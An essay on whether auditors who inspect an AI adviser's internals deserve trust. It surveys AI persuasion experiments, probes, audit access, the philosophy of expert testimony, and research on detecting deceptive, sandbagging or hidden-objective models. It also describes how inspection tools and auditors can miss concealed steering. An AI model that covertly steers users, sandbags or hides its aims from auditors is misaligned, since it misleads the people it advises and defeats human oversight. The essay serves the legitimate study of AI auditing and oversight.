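# Trusting the auditors who inspect an AI adviser's internals

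## Why inspect an AI adviser instead of judging its arguments

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult when deciding what to value or what to do. Many people already use chatbots this way. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the philosopher Will MacAskill observed that people go to AI systems for advice on how to act, for political information and for therapy. Philosophers have also proposed systems built for the purpose. *AI as IA* (2025) describes two of them. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu's adviser would work out what a person's own stated values imply, while Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers prefer a Socratic partner that makes the user think harder. CONSIDER, a prototype described in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), is meant to help people understand moral positions far from their own. Its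 designers regard whether AI can do this reliably as an open empirical question.

An AI adviser could steer users towards a conclusion it favours, by means they would reject if they saw them. Users can guard against this by judging the adviser's arguments on their merits, as they would judge those of a book or a human consultant. Alternatively, someone can look inside the system for signs that it intends to steer them in this way. Few people have the skills, computers or permission to do that, so the work falls to auditors, who are people or organisations outside the developer that examine a model or a developer's practices and report a finding.

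Advice of this kind would matter most in what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines a humanity that has secured itself against extinction and comparable disasters and takes its time to work out which future it truly wants. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives his estimate of its length as centuries or more. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill has spoken of tens of thousands of years, with perhaps ten billion people debating. The reason for waiting is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) adds the danger of value lock-in, where one set of values becomes permanent because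 a global culture converges too early or because a powerful AI imposes its own values or those of one group.

In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggests that AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people keep judging what is right and wrong, or hand that judgement over only gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. This division of labour assumes that people can tell a good moral argument from a bad one when it comes from an AI much more capable than they are.

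People may also have less time than the word "long" suggests. *Long reflection* describes the objection that making humanity safe may itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection is meant to settle, so the safety and reflection stages would overlap. In that case, people would rely on AI advisers while making binding decisions, and would not have millennia to correct a mistake.

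### How judging the arguments can fail

An AI adviser's motives matter when its listeners can't check the premises and steps of its arguments. If they could, they could ignore the motives, because an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who makes it. According to *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, AI will very likely come to reason about ethics better than any human can and raise considerations that nobody has thought of. A person who can't check such arguments learns which one convinces them, not which one is sound. An adviser can also mislead using only true statements, by leaving out whatever counts against its conclusion.

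Asking for more debate, the obvious remedy, gives an adviser that is trying to steer its listener more chances to succeed. Suppose the listener rejects any single bad argument 98 times in 100. After fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real arguments overlap, and a listener may grow suspicious after hearing many of them, so the figure shows only that the risk rises with more attempts, not by how much. A rival adviser arguing the other side would help, provided it is about as able and the audience can tell which of the two is right.

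People also can't reliably tell from a conclusion whether an AI adviser steered them to it. Forethought argues that people who reflect with superintelligent help and make no factual or logical mistakes may still reach very different conclusions, because they start from different moral views and accept different methods of reflection. How surprising or agreeable a conclusion seems is therefore only weak evidence of whether the adviser steered them. Steering could matter for a long time. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists false but catchy ideas, and early decisions that bind later generations, among the things that could block moral agreement.

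*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how persuasive current AI systems are compared with skilled humans. Its four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, compared commercial models with human persuaders who could win cash prizes. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, held a text conversation lasting a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured each shift against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

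| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

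Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation based on the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. That number predicted persuasive effect very closely across human and AI groups (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction), while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to their sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). It is still unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. One possibility the researchers mention is that more claims make it likelier that a listener hears the argument to which they are most receptive, which is also a worry about extended debate.

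These results do not show superhuman persuasion on moral questions. Participants discussed policy stances and a small donation with strangers over text. The effects had also faded when the team re-contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude conversations. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

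Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied values more directly, but on a much smaller scale, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three participants rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral talk. For 26 of the participants, the first chatbot argued for strictness on some cases and leniency on others. Their ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 where it argued for strictness and fell from 7.49 to 7.10 where it argued for leniency. Both shifts were still present two weeks later.

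The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second measurement anyway. The researchers report further analyses that rule out this explanation. They infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation from the fact that participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, which is indirect evidence. The experiment also had no human persuader for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done as well.

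When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, which gives some hope to those who would rather judge arguments. A society that can take centuries to decide could slow its advisers down and check their factual claims. But the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, and a web search can't verify a claim about what is ultimately worth wanting. Judging arguments is still necessary, but it looks too weak to be the only safeguard.

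### What an inspection looks at and what it delivers

Inspectors examine the adviser's internals, which are its weights and activations. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has billions of them. Training sets them, and they stay the same between conversations unless someone retrains the model. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh for each piece of text. Nobody designed the weights or activations to be legible, so none of them are labeled with concepts such as "honesty" or "plan".

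A probe is one way to get something readable out of them. It is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. To look for steering, they would collect conversations of two kinds, some in which the model gives straight advice and some in which it pushes a hidden conclusion. They run the model on each and record the activations at a chosen layer, as a list of numbers *h*. They then fit a second list, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the formula

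*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

comes out near 1 for the steering conversations and near 0 for the straight ones. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. On a new conversation the probe returns a value of *p* between 0 and 1.

A probe score of 0.03 means only that the activations resemble the straight examples more than the steering ones, in whatever respect best separated the two sets. Probes can miss steering or flag straight advice, and any flaw in the examples can distort their scores. Auditors may combine probes with other methods, such as altering activations to see how the advice changes, and then write up what they think the evidence supports. The result is a probability or a reasoned report, never a direct reading of intent. A clean verdict means that the auditors found no sign of an intent to steer.

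An auditor with black-box access sees only what goes into a model and what comes out, while white-box access adds the internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and credits it with working on any kind of model, carrying fewer risks than stronger access, and yielding results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. An adviser that steered users only outside tests could pass any number of black-box tests. Evaluators now worry that models may behave differently when tested. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes an open statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them unobserved.

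*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should look inside AI systems. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that took part in the work, says in a summary of the same title that behaviour alone often fails to give a general understanding of a system, and that good behaviour is more reassuring when an evaluator also knows the reasons for it. Apollo has an interest here, since evaluating models by looking inside them is central to its own plans, but the argument fits steering unusually well because good and bad advisers may write the same sentences and differ only in their reasons. The main drawback is security, because an outsider with the weights could steal or publish them. Apollo suggests secure rooms, or software that lets auditors run tests on internals without being able to copy them.

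Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals. Inspection is a precaution for future advisers that people will trust with more responsibility.

### The chain of reliance

An assembly might have to decide whether to permit digital minds designed never to complain about their work. Forethought gives this as a case where no injured party would speak up, so the assembly could not wait for protest to reveal a mistake. If its members consult an AI adviser that auditors have inspected and cleared, but have not seen its internals themselves, sceptics will object that the inspection has only moved their trust from the adviser to the auditors. The members would be relying on a chain of six links: themselves as readers, the published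 report, the auditor, the tool, the developer who supplies the model, and the copy that finally gives the advice. If each link independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding, all six would hold about 74 per cent of the time.

Members of the public can easily misread a verdict of "no sign of steering" as "no steering", although a hurried search can end in the same words as a thorough one. A good report would let readers tell the two searches apart, but reports can leave out too much for that. According to NPR, the system cards that developers publish with new models often give little detail on how evaluators reached their results.

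Even a competent, honest auditor may run out of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release, but NPR reports that it got four. The voluntary standard that SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Examining a model for hidden intent would presumably take at least as long.

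The auditor's probe may measure the wrong thing. If researchers made their steering examples by telling a model to play a manipulative character, the probe may have learned to detect play-acting. It would then score a sincere-sounding manipulator as harmless.

The developer decides which model the auditor examines. It could hand over a different version from the one it sells, either by mixing up file names or on purpose. An auditor who works on the developer's computers sees only what the developer has loaded there.

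Even if the auditor receives the right model, the assembly consults a running copy with instructions, and perhaps later updates, that the auditor never saw. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues used written instructions, rather than training, to make a chatbot try to persuade people. An auditor could have examined the same weights without those instructions and truthfully reported finding nothing wrong, and the participants would still have talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them.

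## Does inspection remove the need for trust or only move it?

The sceptics' objection to inspection is the relocation argument. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Deliberators can't reliably judge the AI adviser's arguments.
2. They can't check an inspection of its internals either.
3. They therefore accept the auditor's verdict on testimony, which means because the auditor says so.
4. The adviser was hard to trust because it may have interests of its own, knows more than its listeners and makes claims they can't check. All of this is also true of auditors.
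5. So inspection gains nothing.

If this argument is right, people should be as suspicious of the auditors' clean verdict as of the adviser's own assurance that it is honest. The argument's first step is too strong for factual questions, which people can often check, but it is much harder to reject for the moral arguments that matter most in a long reflection.

### Relying on testimony

People know most of what they know by taking an expert's word for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists some of his own beliefs for which he has no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He thinks such beliefs can still be rational, because if person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has good reasons to think that A has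 it, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too. B's evidence is about A, for instance that A has carried out the inquiry that would settle the question.

Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig argues that either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows the result. On both views, testimony is part of knowledge. Anyone who rejects an auditor's clean verdict merely because it is testimony would also have to reject most of physics and medicine.

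Someone who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but Hardwig says this only extends and refines their reliance on experts. He also insists that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who holds the evidence. An auditor who has run tests on the adviser's activations can be that person, but a report from one who has only read the developer's summary adds a link to the chain without adding any evidence.

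A harder problem is that Hardwig's reasoning seems to support deferring to the adviser itself. He thinks a rational layperson should usually defer to whoever knows more, and an AI that reasons about ethics better than any human would seem to qualify. He limits his argument, however, to claims for which there is evidence, and philosophers dispute whether moral claims are of that kind. He also allows a layperson to refuse to defer on the ground that an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter less between equals, who can test each other's arguments and will discover when a colleague argues in bad faith. Bad faith is therefore easier to discover in an auditor, who has equals, than in an adviser far more capable than any human.

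### Checking the auditor instead of the inspection

Deliberators who can't repeat an inspection may still be able to judge the people who carried it out. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He was answering Hardwig, whose later paper *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) describes reliance on experts as at least partly blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have:

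- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of them, including the bodies that award credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record.

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) objects that novices lack the expertise to use this evidence properly. His objection is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

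Goldman doesn't expect novices to follow the experts' technical arguments, but he thinks they may notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers can mislead, since a coached witness gives them too. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. This evidence is especially poor for choosing auditors, because it requires judging people by how well they argue, and the adviser was inspected because people are bad at judging that way. It also requires a second auditor to raise objections, and often there will be only one report.

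Agreement among experts is better evidence, provided they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Levy points out that scientists constantly and properly rely on each other, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell healthy reliance from herding. A certificate in reading a model's internals would be only as reliable as the young institution that issued it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a new field without the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial or healthcare auditing.

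Outsiders can more easily find out about an auditor's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Levy replies that in a bitter dispute each side accuses the other of financial motives, and that scientists without corporate money still want grants and prestige. He doubts that a novice can tell whose interests distort more. He may be right about a quarrel between two research communities, but a novice can see that an auditor whose next contract depends on the developer has a stronger motive to please it than one whose income doesn't.

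People can also find out whether an auditor was in a position to know. Goldman describes someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes who hears a stranger describe the passing traffic, then looks up and sees that the stranger is blindfolded. An auditor who judges a model's hidden intent after seeing only its answers is much like the blindfolded stranger, and a member of the public can discover this without understanding how a probe works.

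Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Most people can't calculate an eclipse, but anyone in the right town can look up and see whether the astronomer's prediction was correct. No similar public event will show whether an AI adviser's moral advice was right, for example about the value of digital minds, so the adviser can't build up such a record on the questions that matter most.

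Auditors can't build an informative track record simply by issuing verdicts. Levy notes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. If an adviser steers people successfully, nothing visibly breaks, and the auditor who cleared it keeps an unblemished record. Auditors can build an informative record only by examining models whose condition someone else already knows. In a planted-flaw test, the organisers give auditors a model with a hidden defect and don't tell them what it is. The public can then count hits and misses without knowing anything about the methods.

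Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful than Goldman about what ordinary people can do. She asks citizens to judge four things:

- expertise, on a scale that rises from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders in the field itself
- honesty, including conflicts of interest and past deception
- responsibility, which means answering objections, submitting to peer review and sharing data
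- whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus.

Anderson tries these criteria on global warming and finds them easy to apply for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web. But global warming is a favourable case, because citizens can find formal statements of consensus and a large published literature. Even there, her method involves reading surveys and reviews of research, which many people never learn to do. An assembly that looks up the inspection of one adviser may find a single report, by an auditor whose contract forbids sharing the data. That auditor would score badly on responsibility, however conscientious they were. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. If the assembly followed that advice, it would still consider the question open after a single report that found no problems.

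People may also ignore good evidence about experts. Anderson herself reports a gap between the scientific consensus on global warming and public opinion in the United States. According to Slater, Huxster and Bresticker, when a scientific issue becomes entangled in politics, cultural values predict better than scientific literacy whether people trust scientists' public claims. Advice about humanity's future values would very probably become entangled in politics too.

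Levy concludes that people use criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. He compares people who use the criteria to settle disputes between experts with experts who judge fields outside their own, which philosophers call trespassing. A citizen who distrusts the whole AI industry would therefore gain little from credentials that the industry recognises.

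This seems right about credentials, consensus and debate, but less convincing about records. Levy accepts that novices can sometimes read a record easily, but says that disputes a record can settle tend not to last, so the ones that persist are those where no such record can help. But the institutions for auditing AI advisers are still taking shape, and their founders could arrange for auditors to have readable records before the disputes begin.

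### Trust and trustworthiness

Part of the relocation argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the word "trust". The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, an attitude of the person who relies on someone, from trustworthiness, a quality of whoever they rely on. She argues that people should aim to trust those who are competent, honest and reliable, not simply to trust more. Deliberators trust somebody both before and after an inspection, so the sceptics would be right that little had changed if the amount of trust were what mattered. But deliberators are better off relying on a party whose honesty people can assess than on one whose honesty nobody can.

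Trust is warranted when one's evidence makes it reasonable to think that the trusted party is competent and honest. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, describe a non-evidential kind of trust that consists in optimism about someone's good nature. That may suit a friendship, but an assembly deciding for other people needs reasons it can show them.

An audit can make people trust an AI adviser more without making the adviser more trustworthy. Verma and colleagues quote an older description of auditing as putting untrustworthy practices into a form that "auditors and the public can be comfortable with". That comfort could leave deliberators worse off than no inspection would, because they would be less watchful while the adviser went on steering them. In *AI auditing AI*, Shark similarly worries that when AI systems audit other AI systems, officials might rely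 on the certificate without questioning the process behind it.

### How auditors differ from the adviser

Auditors share some of the adviser's faults. They have interests, they know more than the public, and most people can't check what they say. Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, for instance when researchers exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders to attract funding. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. But a society has ways of dealing with these faults in auditors that it lacks for the adviser.

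A government can appoint several auditors, and if their mistakes are independent enough, all of them would have to fail at once to mislead the public. It can give some auditors a reason to oppose the others, for example by rewarding anyone who finds a fault that an earlier auditor missed. It can also test auditors on models with planted flaws, and punish those who lie with a fine, a ban or prison. It is less clear what would count as punishing an AI adviser. Its developer can retrain it or shut it down, but only after somebody notices that it is steering the people it advises, and an adviser that foresaw this would have a reason to hide the steering better.

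Human auditors are also unlikely to be as persuasive as an AI that can outdo champion debaters. A dishonest auditor has to get a false report past other specialists, who can read it slowly and may gain from finding the error. This advantage shrinks if auditors delegate the inspection to AI systems, particularly ones closely related to the adviser.

A corrupt auditor also has less control over the outcome than a corrupt adviser. The adviser can speak on everything people care about and choose which conclusion to push, while the auditor answers one question about one model. A corrupt auditor can let a manipulative adviser through but can't decide what it will persuade people of. The damage may be just as great, but someone who wanted to direct humanity's values would have to corrupt the adviser as well as the auditor. No instrument can measure what is worth wanting, but the auditor's question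 is about a physical system that other people can examine.

A society has to create most of these safeguards deliberately. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders don't find a company's internal audits credible, partly because the company rarely shares the results. An outside auditor may be little better if the developer chooses them, pays them and controls what they publish, and if nobody can repeat their work or punish them for lying. In that case, the argument that inspection only moves the need for trust is largely right.

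### Who guards the guardians

If auditors need watching, so do the people who watch them. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this problem the subject of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He had won the prize for developing mechanism design, which the University of Minnesota's *Leo Hurwicz* describes as the art of building institutions that align individual incentives with the goals of society. The lecture opens with two ancient views. The Roman author Juvenal thought it useless to put a wife under guard, because he trusted the guards no more than the wife. Plato had earlier called it absurd to suppose that a city's guardians should need oversight.

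A regress of guards stops if it reaches someone who would behave well without a guard. MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007) gives a simplified account by Hurwicz's son Maxim, in which the theory includes "interveners", people who act altruistically. An incorruptible auditor would be an intervener. Such people probably exist, but an assembly can't tell who they are, and a corrupt auditor would try hard to look like one.

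Overseers can also watch each other. Rival developers, auditors, journalists and courts all have some power to expose or punish one another, and none of them needs authority over all the rest. This arrangement fails when everyone in it gains from silence, which could happen if auditors and journalists depended on the developers for access.

The regress matters less if each round of checking is easier than the one before. Examining a model's activations takes rare skill, but checking whether an auditor found a planted flaw only requires comparing the auditor's report with a sealed answer. Shark holds that humans must stay involved at some point when one AI audits another, and ordinary people could make this comparison. They would still have to trust the organisers to have sealed the right answer, but that takes much less trust than accepting a verdict about an AI's hidden intentions, and lotteries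 and examinations have long required similar trust.

### How much one clean verdict is worth

How much inspection gains depends on the auditor, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that an adviser is either sincere or steering. An honest auditor clears a sincere adviser with probability *a* and mistakenly clears a steering one with probability *b*. With probability *c*, the auditor is compromised by bribery, pressure, dependence or deception, and would clear any adviser.

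A clean verdict can therefore come from an honest auditor or a compromised one. If the adviser is sincere, the probability of a clean verdict is (1 − *c*)*a* + *c*. If it is steering, the probability is (1 − *c*)*b* + *c*. The odds of sincerity are the probability that the adviser is sincere divided by the probability that it is steering. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

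odds after the verdict = odds before × [(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*] / [(1 − *c*)*b* + *c*]

Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to work out how much an expert's opinion should move a novice. If *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, an honest auditor wrongly accuses 1 in 20 sincere advisers and misses 1 in 10 steering advisers. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real auditor.

| Chance that the auditor is compromised (*c*) | Factor by which a clean verdict multiplies the odds | Highest factor that any tool could give (1/*c*) | Probability of sincerity after the verdict, starting from 50 per cent |
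|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | no limit | 90 per cent |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 20 | 87 per cent |
| 0.20 | 3.4 | 5 | 77 per cent |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2 | 64 per cent |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent |

The factor can't exceed 1/*c*, however good the tool is. The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least *c* because a compromised auditor clears steering advisers too.

Taken literally, the claim that inspection gains nothing is false. The fraction's numerator exceeds its denominator by (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*), so a clean verdict is some evidence of sincerity whenever the auditor might be honest and the tool clears sincere advisers more often than steering ones. Even if there is a one-in-five chance that the auditor is corrupt, inspection leaves an assembly noticeably better informed.

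The ceiling still supports much of the sceptics' case, because better science can't make up for an auditor who may be compromised. With *c* at 0.20, a perfect record of catching steering advisers (*b* = 0) would raise the factor only from 3.4 to 4.8. Keeping the imperfect tool and reducing *c* to 0.05 would raise it to 6.6. An assembly that starts at even odds and wants to be 99 per cent sure needs a factor of 99. Even with a perfect tool, a single auditor can supply that only if the chance that they are compromised is about one in a hundred or lower.

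The formula uses the same *c* for sincere and steering advisers, which is probably too optimistic. A developer with something to hide has more reason to pressure the auditor, and a steering adviser might deceive the auditor by itself. Suppose the chance of compromise is 2 per cent when the adviser is sincere and 20 per cent when it is steering. The factor is then 3.4, the same as if the chance were 20 per cent in both cases. Deliberators therefore need to know how likely the auditor is to be compromised when the adviser is steering, and a long history of honest reports on harmless models is little evidence of this.

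The cancer-drug studies that Goldman cites suggest that *c* could be high where sponsors have money at stake. Suppose both groups of studies tested equally good drugs, and the whole difference in their results came from researchers who would never report bad news about a sponsor's product. Then 0.38 × (1 − *c*) = 0.05, which puts *c* at about 0.87 and the ceiling at about 1.15. This estimate of *c* is almost certainly too high, since companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But the studies are still a reason not to assume that *c* is around 0.05 for an auditor whom the developer pays.

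In this model only an honest auditor issues an adverse verdict, so *c* cancels out. The odds that the adviser is steering rise by a factor of (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*), which is 18 with the same numbers, however common corruption is. People who distrust auditors therefore have reason to discount their reassurances but not their warnings, unless they suspect that a competitor paid for the warning.

Readers of the same report will also reach different conclusions, because each has their own estimate of *c*. Someone who thinks an auditor has a 50% chance of being compromised should at most double their odds that the adviser is sincere after a clean verdict, and better inspection tools can't justify a larger increase. Evidence about the auditor could, such as proof that the developer has no control over the auditor's income. So could a clean verdict from another auditor whom that person has separate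 reasons to trust.

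## Whether the inspection tools measure what auditors say they measure

Even an honest auditor can report only what the tools show. The reliability of a clean verdict depends on how often the tools miss an adviser that steers people and how often they flag one that doesn't. Researchers publish figures that look like these two error rates, but they measure them on models built for testing, which may differ from a real adviser in ways that change the rates.

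An inspection tool is valid if, wherever people rely on it, its readings depend on the property it is supposed to measure. Accuracy on a test set doesn't establish this, because a tool can also sort the labelled examples correctly by detecting something else that correlates with the property in that set.

EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, built a case where this happens. Its researchers asked the model Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They attached the same reply to all 120, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was false for the first 60 and true for the other 60. Three AI judges scored the conversations for deception and reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random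 honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The judges can't have found signs of lying in the replies, because every reply was identical. They seem to have guessed what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves. Whether one judge got a question right predicted the label even better, at about 0.82. If an auditor published only the judges' scores, readers would think the judges could recognise dishonesty.

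### The missing examples

Researchers would need a set of real advisers, some known to be steering people and others known to be sincere, to measure error rates directly, and nobody has one. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, note in *Did you lie?* that the field lacks examples of highly capable models with harmful aims, which are what it most wants to catch. Researchers instead use substitutes called model organisms. They instruct a model to lie, or train a hidden aim into it, and test whether their tools detect this.

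Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the labels on these substitutes are themselves doubtful. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. An apparent case may be only a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably has no view about what Alice should believe, just as a stick insect has no plan to fool birds. To tell a plan from a reflex, researchers would have to vary what the model believes about its listener and see whether it adapts.

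The model may instead be playing a role. In a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

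A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. If Gemini believed this, it was mistaken about its identity rather than lying.

Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what it believes. One way is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. But if researchers count as deceptive only the models that write down their deception, their tests can't show whether a detector would catch one that doesn't. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method has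 exposed, and its miss rate probably understates how often a detector would miss lies that no method exposes.

Ordinary labelling mistakes add to this. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in which they pressed models to contradict their own stated beliefs. When GPT-5 reviewed candidate lies using the full record, about a quarter of the labels changed. Steering would be even harder to label, since people can disagree about whether a true but selective answer is manipulative or just short.

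### Planting a flaw and sending in auditors

In a planted-flaw test, the organisers know what they trained the model to do, whatever it believes. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks and colleagues (2025). According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a model with an exploitable reward model, meaning that the program scoring its answers during training gave high scores to answers that didn't deserve them. The resulting model had the hidden aim of collecting such scores, and they trained it further to conceal this.

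Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

This is good evidence that auditors need more than black-box access, but weaker evidence for any particular tool. A team with the training data might work out the model's aim by searching the documents, which wouldn't show whether anyone can read that aim from activations. The test also didn't include harmless models made to look suspicious, so it doesn't show how often the same teams would have wrongly accused one.

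*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as piling up double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Calling all five harmless would have been right for three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly.

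The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors couldn't decide how much to trust them. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors, which they say is too few to estimate error rates. Their result still matters for anyone reading an audit that found nothing wrong, because these auditors were capable specialists with full access to the activations.

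*AuditBench* reports the numbers that these contests lack. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. Several of these behaviours are close to what people would fear from an AI adviser. One is subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is criticising AI regulation when specific laws come up, and a third is trying to make users emotionally attached to the model. An AI investigator had to name the hidden behaviour.

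With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. It did best with three black-box tools that use a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as half-finished texts for the tested model to continue. These raised success to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. White-box tools helped less. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only light training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with tougher training against confessing. The worst tool, which shifts a model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

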